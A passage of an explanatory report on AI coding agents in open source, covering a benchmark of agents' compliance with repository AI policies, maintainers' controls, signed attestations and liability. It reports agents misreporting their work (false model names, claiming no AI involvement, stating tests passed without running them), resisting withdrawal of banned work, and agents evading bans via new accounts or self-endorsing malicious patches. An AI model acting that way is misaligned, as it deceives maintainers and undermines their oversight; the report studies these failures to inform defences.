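- Hand off: the agent must leave a particular step, such as opening the pull request, to a person.

If Ana's compression library were in the benchmark, the agent would receive the crash report and a copy of the library from just before somebody fixed the crash. The researchers rebuilt each copy so the agent couldn't find the real fix in the project's history. The agent then had to write a fix, commit it and fill in a pull request description. The rule was somewhere in the project's files, as it would be for any contributor.

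In the "native" condition, the agent got no further help. In the "reminder" condition, the researchers added one sentence requiring AI-assisted contributions to comply with the repository's AI policy. They put it in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents load when they start. In the "quote" condition, they put the exact rule in that file. In the "feedback" condition, they waited until an unaided agent had broken the rule, then sent it one message that named the clause and asked it to fix its submission.

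A program checked whatever it could observe directly, and a language model judged the rest using human-written rubrics. The researchers checked a random sample of the model's verdicts and found no errors.

### What the agents did

The agents rarely looked for the rules. They opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%), excluding tasks where the rule was already in a file the agent loads automatically. They broke the rule in 248 of the 347 runs, and in 242 of those 248 they had not opened the policy.

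The table gives the percentage of valid runs that complied.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Native | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Reminder | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | Quote | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | Feedback | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Disclose | Native | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| | Reminder | 14 | 31 | 60 | 37 |
| | Quote | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
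| | Feedback | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Verify | Native | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| | Reminder | 48 | 8 | 84 | 46 |
| | Quote | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| | Feedback | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Hand off | Native | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Feedback | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feedback rows count runs that complied unaided as well as those the agent corrected afterwards. GPT-5.3-Codex's 55% for disclosure therefore overstates its response to feedback, since it corrected only 11 of the 25 runs in which it received the message. The range of 77% to 97% for disclosure in the paper's introduction excludes this result. The abstract also states that agents never refused under any condition, although GPT-5.5 refused three times when the researchers quoted the ban.

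Quoting the rule greatly increased disclosure for three of the four agents but made almost no difference to verification. However, a single message after the work was done got nearly every agent to run the checks. GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in one of 25 unaided runs and in all 27 runs where it got the message. It seems to have skipped the tests out of habit, since it ran them as soon as somebody objected.

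Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude's. Agents also ticked boxes stating that no AI had been involved, or wrote that all tests passed without running a matching test. A false name is worse than a missing one for maintainers who later want to find every patch from one model. False names are easy to prevent, because the software that runs the model has the model's name and could add it automatically.

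### Why agents don't withdraw banned work

Without feedback, no agent declined a banned task. After feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its contribution in seven of 30 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in four of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. They suggest that training may never have rewarded agents for stopping, which is plausible but untested.

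They also argue that more capable models resist more. This claim is weaker, because their closest comparison is GPT-5.5's zero withdrawals against GPT-5.3-Codex's two, and they say elsewhere that a difference of one or two runs is within the noise.

The agents had also received conflicting instructions. A user had asked for a fix, and a file in the repository said that the project didn't want one from an AI. Developers have good reason to make agents wary of instructions in a repository, since the hackerbot-claw attacker planted commands in that kind of file. But an agent could treat a ban on AI contributions differently from a command, because obeying a fake ban wastes a little of the user's time, while obeying a fake command could hand over a project's credentials.

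Writing a patch doesn't break a ban on contributions until somebody submits it. Ana may change her own copy of an open-source program however she likes. The benchmark submitted nothing to real projects, and counted commits with a completed description as a submission. Only an explicit refusal counted as compliance, so an agent that fixed the bug and warned Ana not to send the patch would apparently have failed. Ana and the project's maintainers might both want that warning, so a future test should count it separately.

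The samples are small, so no refusals in 30 runs is consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%. With nine or ten runs per agent, the upper limit for handing off is about a third. The researchers chose simple bugs, and each run ended before a maintainer could have replied. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with them.

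Even so, the practical recommendations don't depend much on the exact percentages. Yang and colleagues recommend putting disclosure and verification rules in the file that agents load, and having a bot reply once when a patch breaks them. They tell projects to rely on controls outside the agent for bans and human approval.

### Closing pull requests to outsiders

The strongest control is to accept no patches from strangers. On 13 February 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have write access. On 29 June GitHub added a similar restriction for issues.

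Ladybird, a web browser project, no longer accepts pull requests from anyone but its maintainers. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that the policy doesn't show AI was the only reason for the change. It also describes tldraw and Flue, which automatically close outsiders' pull requests and direct people to issues or discussions. Small groups could always work this way, but *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) argues that agents make it more attractive, because maintainers can now produce more of the code themselves and need less from outsiders.

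This stops every unsolicited pull request, whoever wrote it. An attacker would have to hijack a collaborator's account or become a collaborator, as Jia Tan did. But the project also won't review patches from honest newcomers, even excellent ones. Hora and colleagues quote a less strict policy from PocketBase, a small database server. Its developers closed pull requests, blaming "recent LLM spam", but invited people to open an issue that links to their own modified copy. Ana could still show them her fix that way.

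### Limiting how many each person may open

On 17 June GitHub introduced a milder control, a limit on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a repository at once. Someone who reaches the limit can't open another until they close one or a maintainer merges or closes one. Maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list, and since August they have been able to set one limit for a whole organisation.

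A limit of two or three pull requests per person hardly affects a newcomer with one fix. It should help most when a few people each submit many. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux, describes this problem in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Enthusiastic users were submitting many pull requests that needed nearly identical reviews, and AI made the problem worse.

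Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, but drafts don't, and a developer pointed out that people could use them as a workaround. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026), GitHub replied that maintainers can filter drafts out, and that it might reconsider. Somebody could also get around the limit by registering a second account.

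The limit applies to one repository at a time, which is its largest gap. "Kai Gritun" opened about a hundred pull requests in nearly as many projects, so a limit of one per project would hardly have slowed it. GitHub acknowledges that the limit "does nothing" about someone who sends patches to hundreds of repositories, and says it is exploring controls that would work across them.

*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that since 28 October, maintainers can also exempt people automatically once their accounts reach a chosen age or they have had a chosen number of pull requests merged in that repository. This rewards regular contributors without anyone keeping a list. But an agent can qualify too, because its account ages even when unused and it can get pull requests merged by fixing small bugs. Edouard Choinière, who works on the mapping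 software GRASS, explained in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* that he had left the bypass list empty so that the limit would still protect the project if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

### Have the limits worked?

GitHub has published testimonials about the limit but no before-and-after figures. Nicholas Tindle, who works on the agent software AutoGPT, says it "helped us want to review pull requests again". That is a real benefit if other maintainers feel the same way, but GitHub chose whom to quote.

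The monthly number of patches that maintainers flagged as AI slop doesn't show a clear effect either. Raskin and colleagues found that it stayed about level from May to July, although the limit became available in mid-June. They didn't record which projects had switched it on, and the number could have fallen in some projects while rising in others.

Their data do suggest how much a limit could achieve in two projects that received a lot of slop. In Click, 256 accounts submitted the 291 flagged patches, so even a limit of one open patch each could have blocked at most 35. In Transformers, 298 accounts submitted 454, so the same limit could have blocked at most 156, about a third. These calculations ignore other patches that the same people may have had open, and contributors with only one slot might choose what to send more carefully. Still, a limit per person can't do much when many people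 each send one bad patch.

EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports, from GitHub's own figures, that the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. These figures cover the whole site, so they don't show that the limits failed in the projects that use them. GitHub could compare projects that adopted a limit with similar ones that didn't, and count how many first-time contributors each group lost.

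### Banning accounts

Projects often punish people or their accounts as well as rejecting patches. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against AI slop in the policies they studied. Closing pull requests made up 48% of them, banning or blocking users 21%, and forbidding autonomous agents 14%. Projects may not carry out these written threats, but Raskin and colleagues found 141 flagged patches that maintainers had rejected for breaking an AI policy.

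A ban stops only one account, and both MJ Rathbun and the agent in AISI's test considered switching to another. GitHub can remove a reported account from every project at once, but the operator can still register a new one.

Bans can also affect the wrong people. The developers of Requests, a Python library, threaten to ban accounts that behave like bots "whether they belong to a human or not". Maintainers rejected 82 of the flagged patches because of the author's profile, and bots rejected another 12 for the same reason. On Transformers, a bot flags accounts that copy an unusual number of repositories within 24 hours. It also flags new accounts, which include those of every honest newcomer to GitHub.

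The developers of Vitest, a testing tool, use a check that takes less work. They label pull requests that seem automated "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds. Ana could pass this check with one sentence, but so could an agent that writes like a person. The check would mainly catch patches that nobody is following up.

### Ending curl's bug bounty

Curl's developers had a different problem, because they were paying for reports of security flaws. According to Chiang, their bounty programme had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities since April 2019 and paid more than $100,000. In earlier years over 15% of reports were real, but from 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the developers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20.

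They announced the end of the bounty on 26 January 2026 and closed it five days later, to remove the incentive to invent reports. Anyone can still report a flaw privately through GitHub or by email, including someone who believes a chatbot's false report or wants credit for finding a flaw. Honest researchers who relied on the payments lose that income, and curl may lose some of their work. Chiang gives no figures for the reports that came after the bounty ended.

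Curl kept accepting pull requests because nobody has to spend time on one until it passes about 200 automated test jobs. The tests are the same for newcomers and regular contributors, and nobody needs to know who sent the code to run them. However, a wrong fix that passes the tests still reaches a reviewer. Smaller projects may also find this approach hard to copy, since someone has to write and maintain the tests.

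### Vouch and shared lists of trusted people

In February, Mitchell Hashimoto, the programmer behind Ghostty, released a system called Vouch. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, quotes his summary: "Unvouched users can't contribute to your projects." According to the project's own description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), a collaborator writes "vouch" or "denounce" in a comment, and the program adds the person's username to a text file, with a minus sign for a denunciation. An automated job looks up the author of each new pull request and can close the request if nobody has vouched for them. Each project decides whom to vouch for and what a denunciation means.

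Projects can also read one another's files, so a contributor trusted by one may be accepted by another. In *Show HN*, a developer called rosslazer describes collecting these files from across GitHub to calculate a reputation score, in which vouches from popular projects count for more. He next plans to let projects use his data to approve contributors automatically.

Vouch would probably have closed MJ Rathbun's patch automatically, because nobody at matplotlib would have vouched for an unknown account. It would be less effective against an agent that had first earned a good record elsewhere, especially if projects share their lists of vouched accounts, because the agent's operator might then need to win over only the least careful project. Jia Tan would certainly have been on xz's list. Chiang argues more generally that entry limits reduce the number of patches but don't solve the problem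 of trust.

A project can also let everyone in except people it has denounced, but a new account is enough to get around that.

If Ana has a fix ready and knows nobody in the project, she must first find someone willing to vouch for her. That may take one friendly conversation, or it may make her give up. A mistaken denunciation is more serious. Ghostty's developers publish their list of denunciations and note that other projects may use it, so one maintainer's wrong guess about AI use could shut a person out of projects whose maintainers never saw the patch. Hashimoto calls the system experimental, and there seem to be no published figures on how many bad patches it stops or how many newcomers it turns away.

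### Machine-readable rules

The llama.cpp instruction is a simple rule file for agents. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate one, the Agent Governance Manifest. In it, a project would state which parts of its code are risky, what evidence a change to each part needs, and what a person must confirm. The contributor's agent would read the manifest and prepare a package of evidence, the contributor would confirm it, and a report would list anything missing. Maintainers would still decide whether to accept the patch. Gao and colleagues audited 50 repositories and found many instruction files for agents, but no project with a complete arrangement of this kind.

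Fifteen people reviewed contributions with and without the manifest's materials. They identified the correct risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the materials, compared with 15 of 37 without them. Another 15 people used the manifest to prepare 45 contributions, and 41 of the resulting packages passed a strict format check.

These results show that people can use the manifest, but not that reviewers caught more bad patches, because identifying a risk label is a different task from finding a bug. The people preparing the packages were also trying to comply. An agent that never opens the manifest would send no package, and a project could automatically reject its patch. But an agent that writes "all tests pass" without running them could make the same claim in a package that passes the format check. The project can't catch that unless it runs the tests itself, as curl does.

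Honest contributors would have more paperwork, although their agents could do most of it. For a three-line fix, Ana might reasonably decide that preparing the required evidence was more trouble than living with the bug. A project could ask for very little evidence when a change is small and affects only low-risk code.

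## What could signed attestations prove?

Maintainers who doubt an agent's report of its tests can rerun them. They could also ask for an attestation from a machine that neither the agent nor its operator controls. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement about how a piece of software was written, reviewed or built. Package registries already publish attestations about builds, and several groups want to extend them to coding agents.

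### From a file to a public record

Suppose Ana's project releases a new version of its compression library, and a build service wants to sign a statement about the archive.

The service first has to identify the archive exactly, which it can do with a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern function nobody knows how to find two files that have the same hash. A user who downloads the archive can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the statement to confirm that the statement is about that file.

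The statement usually follows the in-toto format, which the Cloud Native Computing Foundation hosts. Each statement has a subject, which lists the hashes of the files it covers, and a predicate, which contains the claims. It also names the predicate's type so that programs can interpret the claims. Anyone can define a new type, and people have begun to do so for statements about agents.

Someone then has to sign the statement. Traditionally a maintainer kept a private key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes that chore:

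1. Ana's computer creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. She logs in with an existing account, such as her email account.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the temporary key to her email address.
4. Her computer signs the statement and deletes the private key. A timestamp shows that she signed while the certificate was valid.

An automated job can do the same with a token from GitHub that names the repository and workflow instead of a person.

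Finally, Sigstore adds the signature to a public log. The log combines its entries in a tree of hashes, so its operator can't alter an old entry without changing the hash at the top. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, roughly one for each layer of the tree. If someone breaks into Ana's email account and signs as her, she can find the signature in the log. But the log keeps signed statements whether or not they are true.

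### SLSA's levels

A signed record is useful only if it contains the right facts. SLSA is a framework from the OpenSSF that sets out what a build record must contain and how well the build platform must protect it. The current version, 1.2, was released in November 2025, and its main addition is a set of levels for source code (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The package comes with a record of its build | The project uses version control |
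| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | The hosting platform preserves the history and issues a record of each change |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from them | The platform enforces the project's own rules on protected branches |
| 4 | None yet | Two trusted people must agree to every change |

SLSA's build levels differ mainly in how hard the record is to forge. The specification describes forgery as trivial at level 1 and beyond most attackers at level 3.

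A level 3 build record would have made the xz attack harder. The altered build script was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so a distribution that accepted only builds from the repository would not have received it. Jia Tan could have committed the script instead, but then anyone reading the repository might have noticed it. SLSA's developers likewise say that the framework doesn't stop malicious producers but can force their code into public view.

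Source level 4 deals more directly with agents, because SLSA's *Source* defines a "trusted person" as a human the project has authorised to propose and approve changes. An AI reviewer's approval would therefore not count, and neither would the endorsement in AISI's test, where an agent used a second account to endorse its own malicious patch.

The rule also stops a developer from being the only person to approve a patch that their agent submitted from a bot account. At level 4, either one trusted person must submit a change and another must review it, or two trusted people must review it. A patch from a bot's account therefore needs two human reviewers.

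SLSA does, however, let a project permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, and gives Dependabot, which updates dependencies, as an example. A trusted robot must act in "explicitly defined contexts" and have an identity and code that no one can influence alone. That definition suits a program that makes the same kind of edit every time. MJ Rathbun, which could rewrite its own personality file, would be a poor fit. Cline's issue bot is a harder case, since an attacker could change what it did by writing an issue, without touching its code. Before exempting a coding agent, a project should probably also check who can influence what the agent reads.

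### Proposals for recording what agents did

SLSA's source records cover who changed the code and which controls applied, but they needn't include the model or its instructions. *Predicate Specification*, a draft from May 2026, proposes an in-toto predicate that would record both. Every commit by an agent would carry an attestation that names the model and the instructions governing the agent, and states whether a person approved the result. The predicate sorts authorship into "human", "ai-assisted" and "ai-autonomous", and has an optional field for the human share as a fraction. That fraction could be hard to fill in honestly. If Ana wrote a one-line prompt and the agent wrote three lines of code, her share could be zero if measured by code, or more than half if measured by ideas.

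Agent Trace, a format proposed by the company behind the Cursor editor, works at a finer scale by linking ranges of lines to the model and conversation that produced them. With this record, a maintainer puzzled by Ana's length check could look up what she had asked for. Gao and colleagues classify Agent Trace as a traceability tool, which they distinguish from a project's rules about what evidence a change needs. A reviewer with ten minutes might get little help from a full transcript.

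In July 2026 the TODO Group (2026), a network of people who manage open-source work inside companies, described a demonstration that combines in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore with decentralised identifiers. Holders of these identifiers prove control of them with a key and don't need a central company to issue them. A set number of people must approve a change, which prevents an agent from merging its own work. The attestations can move with the code, so users could still verify them after a project left GitHub.

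If each agent had its own identity, Ana could sign a statement that a certain key belongs to an agent acting for her, on one project, until the end of the month. If the agent misbehaved, the project could reject that key and still accept Ana's own patches. Copilot and Devin already use separate accounts, but those accounts identify the product, not necessarily the person who started it. Beyond Identity, a company that sells identity software, proposes that every commit, human or AI, carry a signature tied to a verified identity. This plan suits an employer with a staff directory better than a project that takes patches from strangers.

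No major open-source project seems to require any of these agent records yet. The OpenSSF itself may not treat them as a substitute for a responsible person. In April, *Add AI Contribution Policy for OpenSSF Technical Initiatives* (justaugustus, 2026) proposed a draft policy that is permissive about AI tools but prohibits fully autonomous contributions by default.

### An attestation for Ana's patch

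Suppose Ana rents an agent that runs on a hosting company's computers. It writes the fix for the crash on empty files, she approves it, and the company signs a record. In plain fields, with invented details, the attestation might look like this:

```
Hash:            commit 7b1e40c9...
Model:           Claude Opus 5.5
Operator:        ana@example.org
Tests run:       full test suite, 214 passed, 0 failed
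Human approver:  ana@example.org, 5 December 2026, 14:02
Signer:          Example Agent Hosting
```

The company's signature covers all six fields, but the evidence behind each is different.

| Field | Who vouches for it | How it could be false or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Anyone who recalculates it | The project may merge a modified copy with another hash |
| Model | The hosting company, from its logs | The company may pass requests to another supplier, which serves a different model |
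| Operator | The service that Ana logged in with | Somebody stole her account, or "Ana" is an invented name |
| Tests run | The hosting company | The agent weakened the tests, or they don't cover the bug |
| Human approver | The hosting company, which saw her account approve | The agent used her open session, or she approved without reading |
| Signer | The authority that issued the certificate | An attacker gained the ability to sign as the company |

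The hash in Ana's attestation may not match any commit in the project's history, because merging a patch can change its hash. Kernel maintainers apply patches from emails, which creates new commits with new hashes, and "rebase and merge" on GitHub does the same. The company could attest to the changed lines instead, but maintainers often edit those too. The project's own platform would have to issue a second record that links the merged commit to the original.

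The model field is more reliable when the hosting company fills it in than when the agent does. In the compliance tests by Yang and colleagues, two models sometimes signed their work as Claude's. But an operator who runs an open-source agent at home controls the software that writes the field and can enter any name.

A project can check the test results by running the tests again, but it has no equivalent check for a human's approval. A physical security key that Ana has to touch would be good evidence that somebody was present, and the company could also record how long the patch was open on her screen. Neither would show that she noticed that the fix treats damaged files as empty.

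If the agent runs on Ana's computer with access to a shell and her keys, it could fill in all six fields of the record, including her approval, and sign it itself. SLSA's third build level prevents a similar problem by keeping the signing key away from user-defined build steps. Without the same separation, an attestation about an agent is little better than the unsigned disclosure labels that agents already write.

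### How a valid record named the wrong repository

A signer can follow its procedure correctly and still rely on a bad identity check, as a flaw in npm showed in 2026. npm's Trusted Publishing feature lets a project release packages without storing a long-lived password. Instead, according to Larson's guidance for the OpenSSF, the registry exchanges a signed identity token from the build service for a short-lived credential with narrow permissions. When the job runs on GitHub or GitLab from a public repository, npm also publishes a record of where and how the job built the package.

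The flaw was that npm compared only the repository's name, although GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the token (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Suppose Ana tells npm to trust "ana/compress" and then renames her GitHub account. An attacker could register the name "ana", create a repository called "compress" and add a workflow file with the filename npm expected. GitHub would truthfully certify that the job came from "ana/compress", and npm would let the attacker publish Ana's package.

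The malicious release would also have a valid build record. Nothing in the record would be forged, since the attacker's repository would have the name listed there. A careful user who compared that name with the project's old address would find a match.

Bloom Security found the flaw and demonstrated the attack on its own package. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were minor. Bloom researcher Golan Myers said nobody knew whether anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

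The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes Bloom's disclosure, in which Myers compares npm's check to a lock tied to a house's address, so the next occupant gets the key when the owner leaves. He says the problem affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package. Once a repository had published one, npm used the permanent number.

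Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and didn't answer six later messages. On 28 July, GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described the company's recent work on securing both services. GitHub released a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless the project uses it to publish within two days, and the first release binds it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub hasn't said whether it bound configurations that projects had used to publish before the change.

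npm also has a second safeguard that could have limited the damage. Under staged publishing, an automated job can only prepare a release, and a maintainer must approve it with a second login factor. npm's documentation says that approval requires "proof of presence", so the job's own token isn't enough. An attacker who had claimed Ana's old repository name could have prepared a malicious version but would have needed her to release it. Since 3 September new configurations have allowed staging by default, and maintainers choose whether to permit direct publishing too.

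### Does a signature show that anyone understood the code?

An attestation can prove that a particular key signed a statement. If the signing platform is sound, the attestation can also show that a certain process ran. Critics object that neither fact shows whether anyone understood the code, and understanding is much of what projects want from a human contributor. Every field in Ana's attestation could be true even if the patch it accompanies loses people's data.

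SLSA's developers list code quality among the things the framework doesn't cover. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a talk for software security specialists, also lists "Malicious but properly-built source code" among the problems that SLSA can't solve alone. Even at source level 4, where two-party review requires two people to agree to a change, a platform can't measure how carefully they read it.

Attackers have already published malware with valid records. Proulx (2026) examined malicious npm packages from Red Hat that passed every check. The attackers had used a workflow on a temporary branch, and npm checked the workflow's filename but not the branch. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, September 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance. Attackers also target maintainers. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland describes strangers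 who asked the maintainers of very popular JavaScript packages to install fake "review software". Malware on a maintainer's computer may be able to start a genuine release, which would get a genuine record.

Defenders of attestations can reply that tracing is valuable even when prevention fails. In the Red Hat case, the record correctly showed the temporary branch, but Proulx complains that nobody checked it. A user's software could have refused any release that didn't come from the main branch. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* similarly says that provenance helps investigators after an incident and blocks bad releases where someone enforces a policy.

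A missing provenance record can also be a warning. Endor Labs traced an attack that began with popular npm packages such as keyv and spread to at least 384 packages, typically through stolen publishing tokens and without provenance. The malicious Cline release also lacked its usual record. Users' tools could have stopped many of these installations by rejecting releases that lacked a record when earlier releases had one. Automatic checks matter more as agents choose packages for people. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. Developers won't read that many build records, but a program can check them.

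Projects could similarly use records of agents' work to find every patch from one model, more reliably than with disclosure labels. If MJ Rathbun's pull requests had carried a verified operator identity, the maintainers of the other projects it approached could have found its patches even if it had switched accounts. In AISI's test, the maintainers could have used such an identity to contact the institute as soon as they saw the malicious code.

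Revocation lets a project stop accepting an operator's signatures immediately, but it doesn't remove anything the project has already merged. Somebody still has to review the old patches, as Lasse Collin did after the xz attack, though with a good record they would know where to look.

On balance, the defenders are right about operators who expect others to find them, such as companies, government bodies and developers with a reputation. SLSA's developers expect signed records at build level 2 to deter people who face legal or financial risk. But MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator would have had no reason to register an identity. Unless a project requires attestations from everyone, an agent without one looks like a person who hasn't bothered to provide one.

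### Proving that a person stands behind an account

In 2024 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove that they are people. An issuer, perhaps a government office, would check that each applicant is a real person and give each person only one credential. A contributor could then prove to a project that they hold a credential without revealing their name, and two projects couldn't use it to link the contributor's accounts.

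This would make bans more effective, because a project could recognise a banned person behind a new account without knowing who they are. Running a hundred accounts like "Kai Gritun" would also be harder, because the operator would need a hundred people's credentials.

But a credential wouldn't show who wrote a patch. Ana could let her agent use hers, and someone short of money might sell theirs. A well-funded group like the one that may have been behind "Jia Tan" could employ a real person to hold one.

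No major open-source project seems to require personhood credentials from its contributors. Debian has long used a simpler version for its developers, who need existing developers to sign their keys, usually after meeting them and checking an identity document. That is reasonable for someone who will have power over an operating system, but it is a lot to ask of someone submitting a three-line fix.

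### Privacy and the cost to volunteers

SLSA deliberately supports anonymous and pseudonymous contributors, and its documentation states that nothing in the specification requires people to reveal their legal identity. It notes that open-source projects often care more about an account's history than about a legal name. One of SLSA's principles is to "Trust code, not individuals". Allowing pseudonyms protects people who would be in danger if their government or employer knew about their work, but it also means that a perfect SLSA record might lead only to a pseudonym, as the investigation of xz did.

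Signing can expose more private information than people expect. If Ana signs with her email account, Sigstore puts her address in a public log designed to be permanent. Session records carry a greater risk, because a conversation with an agent may contain passwords, a customer's data or an embarrassing question. A project could ask for a hash of the transcript and leave the transcript itself with Ana. If she produced it later in a dispute, the hash would show whether she had edited it. But she could also delete it, as MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's machines.

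Platforms do most of the work of creating build records. npm generates them automatically for public packages published from GitHub or GitLab, so a maintainer may only have to set up a workflow once. Staged publishing adds a manual approval for each release. The approval takes a minute or two, but an urgent security fix has to wait until a maintainer is available to approve it.

Volunteers who avoid the large platforms have fewer options. npm accepts trusted releases only from the cloud services of GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI, and doesn't yet support a project's own build machines. PyPI is also selective about which services it trusts. In a discussion of *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens*, a commenter quotes PyPI's rule that a "home-grown or personal use" identity service isn't eligible, and asks whether everyone will eventually have to go through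 GitHub. SLSA's developers defend relying on a few platforms because experts can inspect them thoroughly. But this also means one mistake can affect many projects. In the npm flaw, a single mistaken check exposed more than 1,500 packages whose maintainers had done nothing wrong.

Someone who maintains a project alone cannot meet Source level 4, because it requires a second trusted person. Collin could have met it only by giving someone else authority over xz, and the person who offered to help was Jia Tan.

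## Who is liable when an agent's patch causes harm?

Investigators can use a signed record to find out whom to question about a patch. Anyone injured by the patch also needs a person or company that is legally required to pay.

Suppose Ana's agent fixes the compression library's crash on empty files by making the library treat every unreadable file as empty. Ana submits the patch without noticing this, a volunteer maintainer merges it, and a foundation hosts the project. A company builds the free library into an internet-connected heater, which goes on sale in the European Union in January 2027. The heater keeps its temperature limit in a compressed file. When that file becomes damaged, the library reports it as empty, and the heater runs without a limit and burns a customer.

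No court seems to have decided a case like this. The customer could try to claim from Ana, the maintainer, the foundation, the company or the agent's developer, but some of these claims are much more likely to succeed than others.

### The company that sold the heater

In the EU, her best claim is against the company. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not at fault. It counts software as a product, and manufacturers are also liable for defective components they build in.

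A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The customer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but a court must presume the defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A heater that runs past its own temperature limit probably qualifies, so she may not need to find the patch or show that an agent wrote it.

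The company has few defences. It can't reduce what it owes her by blaming Ana or the maintainer, because a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't lower a manufacturer's liability. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw, but that defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not the company's own knowledge. Testing the heater with one damaged file would have revealed the flaw.

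The directive covers injury, the loss of private data, and damage to property that isn't used only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. If the same patch had corrupted a business's archives, the business would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law.

In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the new directive's coverage from products marketed "after 9 December 2026" to those marketed "after 8 December 2026". The old directive continues to cover products marketed before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered a product first sold on that day.

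Each country must also pass its own law to put the directive into effect. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until Austria passes that law, a customer there can't normally enforce the directive itself against a private company.

### Ana, the maintainer and the foundation

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. According to its explanatory recitals, contributing to such software doesn't count as putting it on the market. If a company builds the software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim from that company but not from the software's non-commercial developers. The exception doesn't distinguish between code from a person and code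 from an agent.

An open-source licence alone doesn't exempt the library from the directive. The directive would apply if the foundation sold the library, or supplied it in exchange for personal data that it used for purposes such as advertising.

Ordinary national negligence law still applies to all three. The customer could argue that Ana should have read the patch properly, but would have to show that Ana owed a duty of care to strangers who buy heaters, that a careful contributor would have caught the mistake, and that Ana's negligence caused the burn even though the maintainer and the company could also have caught it. That would be difficult, and a claim against the maintainer would face much the same obstacles. A foundation that only hosts the project had even less to do with the mistake.

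Ana's position could be worse if she knew that heaters used the library and she ignored a warning about damaged files. If she ran the agent as part of her job, her employer would usually be liable for her carelessness. An operator who lets an agent submit patches unread, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would find it harder to show reasonable care, but the customer would first have to identify the operator.

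### How far a licence disclaimer reaches

Open-source authors give their code away without knowing who will use it or for what. A hobbyist who earns nothing from a library can't buy insurance against every possible use, so nearly all open-source licences disclaim liability. The widely used MIT licence supplies software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". Tort is the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence, that don't depend on a contract.

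The disclaimer best protects the library's authors against claims by the heater company, which copied the library under that licence and paid nothing for it. The customer bought a heater without ever seeing the licence, and an agreement between other people can't ordinarily take away her claim for an injury. Under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), nobody has to accept the licence to receive or run a program, so it would be hard to argue that a mere user had agreed to its terms. A court might still treat the disclaimer as a warning when deciding how much care the authors owed.

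Many legal systems also refuse to enforce disclaimers for deliberate harm, so the licence would not have protected whoever was behind "Jia Tan". The company can't use a disclaimer of its own either, because the directive doesn't let manufacturers limit their liability to an injured person by contract.

### What "full responsibility" means

The Linux kernel's developers require anyone who submits AI-generated code to take "full responsibility" for it. This requirement is a condition for taking part in the project, not a promise to compensate people who buy products that contain the code, so it is compatible with the kernel's licence, which disclaims liability.

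A project also can't transfer anyone's legal duties to Ana by declaring her responsible in its contributing guide. The heater company, for example, remains liable to its customer.

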